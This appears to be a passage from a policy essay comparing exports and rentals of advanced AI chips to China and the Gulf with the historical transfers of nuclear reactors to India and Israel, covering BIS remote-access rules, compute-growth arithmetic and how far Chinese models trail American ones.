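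The seller must get the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies after delivery. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese customers can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

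BIS also argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting. The American note of 1970 on India's peaceful-use pledge similarly set out the seller's reading of an old agreement years after delivery. But BIS is in a stronger position than the State Department was then, because data-centre owners want to buy more chips, while India needed nothing further from the United States for CIRUS.

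Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented compute mattered to large Chinese firms. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", but he said this a day after the rule took effect, too early to know. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which bureaus don't usually say in their own announcements. Disagreements within the government make it harder to predict how strictly BIS will apply the rule.

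### Gulf purchases

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are trying to become AI powers by importing nearly all the hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much compute most countries, including these two, could import. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If the chips perform at the B300's rated speed, each company's full allotment has the processing power of about 120,000 H200s, roughly twelve times as much as several Chinese internet companies each obtained a year later.

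The Gulf states' purchases of AI chips resemble Canada's sale of a reactor to India more closely than China's purchases do, because the supplier's government approves and promotes them. American companies are also partners in some of the Gulf data centres and would notice many changes in how the chips are used. Canadian staff left Trombay once CIRUS was working, but a cloud company that runs its own equipment abroad stays as long as it has customers.

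### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend series, the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's products, still depends on foreign technology. The Congressional Research Service says some experts regard high-bandwidth memory as a key obstacle to making such chips in China. This memory is made of stacked chips placed next to the processor to speed up data transfer, and South Korean firms make most of it. BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. In September 2025, ChangXin, the company leading China's effort to make it, could still buy American chipmaking machines.

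Chinese factories need foreign machines as well. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. Those figures leave out Dutch and Japanese machines and American ones sold through other countries. The United States and its allies also keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits out of China. Chinese firms responded by stockpiling equipment before new controls took effect and by having foreign factories make chips to their designs. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks on such orders.

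Outsiders could disrupt Chinese chipmaking more easily than they could India's separation plant, because a chip factory needs spare parts, chemicals and new machines for as long as it operates. The Indian plant needed nothing that foreign suppliers could withhold.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many years China would need to catch up. Bessent said its chips were "probably many years behind", but he was defending American policy and gave no measurement. CNA reports only that Chinese alternatives have not yet matched some of the H200's capabilities. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American companies out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. Beijing's instructions to companies to use Chinese processors for inference and save imported ones for training partly support his argument.

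Running CIRUS helped Indian engineers design the Dhruva reactor, whereas a company that trains models on Nvidia chips learns very little about how to manufacture chips.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Imported reactor | AI chips bought outright | Compute rented abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the need | Fixed: 5 to 6 kg of plutonium for a first bomb | Grows several times a year for a leading model | The same as for bought chips |
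| Working life | More than 40 years | About 5 years or more, but newer chips overtake them sooner | The length of the contract |
| Second stage the buyer must supply | Separation plant and weapon design | Data centre, electricity, software, training data and engineers | Software, training data and engineers |
| Substitutes | Another foreign seller, or a home-built reactor in 6 to 12 years | Weaker chips in larger numbers, Chinese chips, smuggled chips | Another landlord, or bought chips |
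| Visibility to inspectors | Reactor easy to see, separation plant easy to hide | Large data centres visible, individual chips easy to hide | The landlord has records of its customers |
| Seller's hold after delivery | Weak once the buyer has fuel and heavy water | Weak over delivered chips, strong over the next order | Strong: the landlord can cut off access at once |

How long a chip stays in use depends on what else the buyer can get. A B300 has about 3.4 times the processing performance of an H200, so a company that can buy either has little reason to keep using H200s for its largest training runs, while a company that cannot buy the B300 has good reason to. H200 prices have tripled in mainland China, which shows that an older chip can gain value when its replacement is banned.

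Imported reactors and imported AI chips both depend on a second stage that the import does not supply, but the stage for chips is much more ordinary. A plant for separating plutonium suggested a weapons programme. Chips need electricity, buildings and engineers, which any large cloud company needs, so their presence reveals little about the buyer's intentions.

Satellites can spot a large data centre, like a reactor, by its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But outsiders cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a model to help design weapons or recommending videos. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how the reactor has changed it. Members of the US Congress have proposed security standards for exported chips, which could help the seller trace them. Those standards would address diversion better than misuse by a licensed buyer.

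Another difference is that a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas India had to make 5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium for each device. A developer that is behind can also download an open-weight model, or use a leading model's answers to help train its own. Both reduce the compute it needs to reach a given level of capability, though neither gives it new chips.

A chip seller's influence comes mostly from future sales. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China would then still be buying chips, and they would still be behind the most advanced ones. Canada and France could make no comparable offer after delivering their reactors, because neither India nor Israel needed a better reactor for its first bomb.

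### A need that keeps growing

Suppose a follower imports a cluster, a large group of linked chips, that can complete a leading developer's training run in three months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the same cluster can complete only a fifth of the next year's run in three months, and a twenty-fifth of the following year's.

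Running the cluster for longer does not solve the problem. It would need 15 months to finish the next year's run, and more than six years for the one after, by which time the leaders would be far ahead. If training compute multiplies by *g* each year, an unchanged cluster can do 1/*g*ⁿ of a leading run after *n* years:

| Yearly growth in training compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
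| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Fourfold | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| Fivefold | 20% | 4% | 1% |

By comparison, a reactor like Dimona made enough plutonium for about two bombs in its first full year. After three years it had made enough for about six, and the first two were just as useful even though other countries had larger arsenals.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong could perform about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in three months at 40 percent of full speed, enough for 18 training runs of 10^26 operations. Leading runs were roughly that size in January 2025, when American regulators chose the figure. If they grew fivefold a year, they would have been about 19 times larger by November 2026. The whole stockpile, linked into one cluster, would then be enough for about one leading run, and a year later it would be enough for a fifth of one. At threefold annual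 growth, it would cover about two and a half runs in November 2026. This is only a rough illustration, because companies seldom publish the compute they use.

The growth could also slow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company found that refining a model after its initial training gave better returns for the money. A few years of slow growth would make imported chips more like reactors, because a single purchase would keep its value for longer.

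The calculation also assumes that the follower wants to match the leaders. A government might instead want a specific ability, such as software that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. On that trend, a cluster that could barely train a model with the desired ability this year could train it in a little over a month next year. For such a buyer, a single large import might be enough, as it was for India and Israel.

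The comparison depends mainly on whether the importer needs a model that keeps up with the best available or one that reaches a fixed level of capability. For companies competing for customers, an older model is often a poor substitute for the current best. A military or criminal user may only need to reach a fixed level, although defenders would also have better models by then. A state that wants to use its model widely also needs chips for inference, so it cannot put all its imported chips into training.

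French help probably brought Israel's bomb forward by four to eight years, and that gain was permanent. For an AI follower, replacing every H20 with an H200 would give six times the computing power, equal to about 13 months of progress at fivefold annual growth. If the follower then bought nothing more, it would fall behind the leaders by almost another year with each year that passed.

### Who compares chips with nuclear technology

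In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and keep them from terrorists and other dangerous users. They also draw on nuclear deterrence, because they expect rival states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to overwhelming AI power.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes a narrower comparison between compute and uranium. Both are physical inputs that few organisations can produce, and governments can count them and deny them to particular users. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them.

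Comparing chips to uranium works well for monitoring but poorly for estimating how long an import remains useful, because a reactor uses up its fuel while chips keep working. Chips are more like the reactor, and a trained model is more like the plutonium. But unlike plutonium, a model can be copied and improved, and someone else can train a better one with the same equipment.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against trying to stop powerful AI from spreading, the policy that often follows from the comparison. They doubt that governments can do it, because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and the cost of matching an existing model keeps falling. They would focus on protecting society against misuse, and they warn that restricting AI to a few organisations would create new dangers.

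Their argument is strongest for abilities that leading models already have, since the compute these require falls each year. It is weaker for the newest abilities, which still take very large clusters. The nuclear histories partly support both sides. Separation chemistry was public by the 1950s and India used it successfully, but India still needed heavy water and a reactor.

Export controls based on compute also need frequent revision. The IAEA can keep its threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades because the physics does not change. Under the new BIS limit of 12 million points, a Chinese customer will be able to do more every year as training methods improve, but the compute allowed will become less adequate for training a leading model.

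### How far followers trail the leaders

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It measured how long Chinese models took to match the scores of leading American models on an index that combines many tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

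Neither figure measures how much time imported chips save. Chinese developers had foreign chips throughout the period, including H800s and H20s bought legally, older stockpiles, smuggled chips and rented ones. The seven-month gap is therefore for developers who could import chips under restrictions. Measuring the time saved would require comparing them with similar developers who had no imported chips, and there are none at the frontier. The British figure is even less direct, because some American companies release open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed.

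Other factors also affect the gap. Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers, read published work and can learn from the answers of American models. A leading company that holds back its best model for safety testing appears less far ahead than it is. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which can make a follower look closer than it would on unfamiliar work.

If compute alone determined ability and grew fivefold a year, a seven-month gap would mean that the leaders were using about two and a half times as much compute as the followers. The actual difference could be much larger, because published methods and copying help followers keep up. Cutting off chip supplies could also take a year or more to affect test scores, since developers would keep using the chips they already had.
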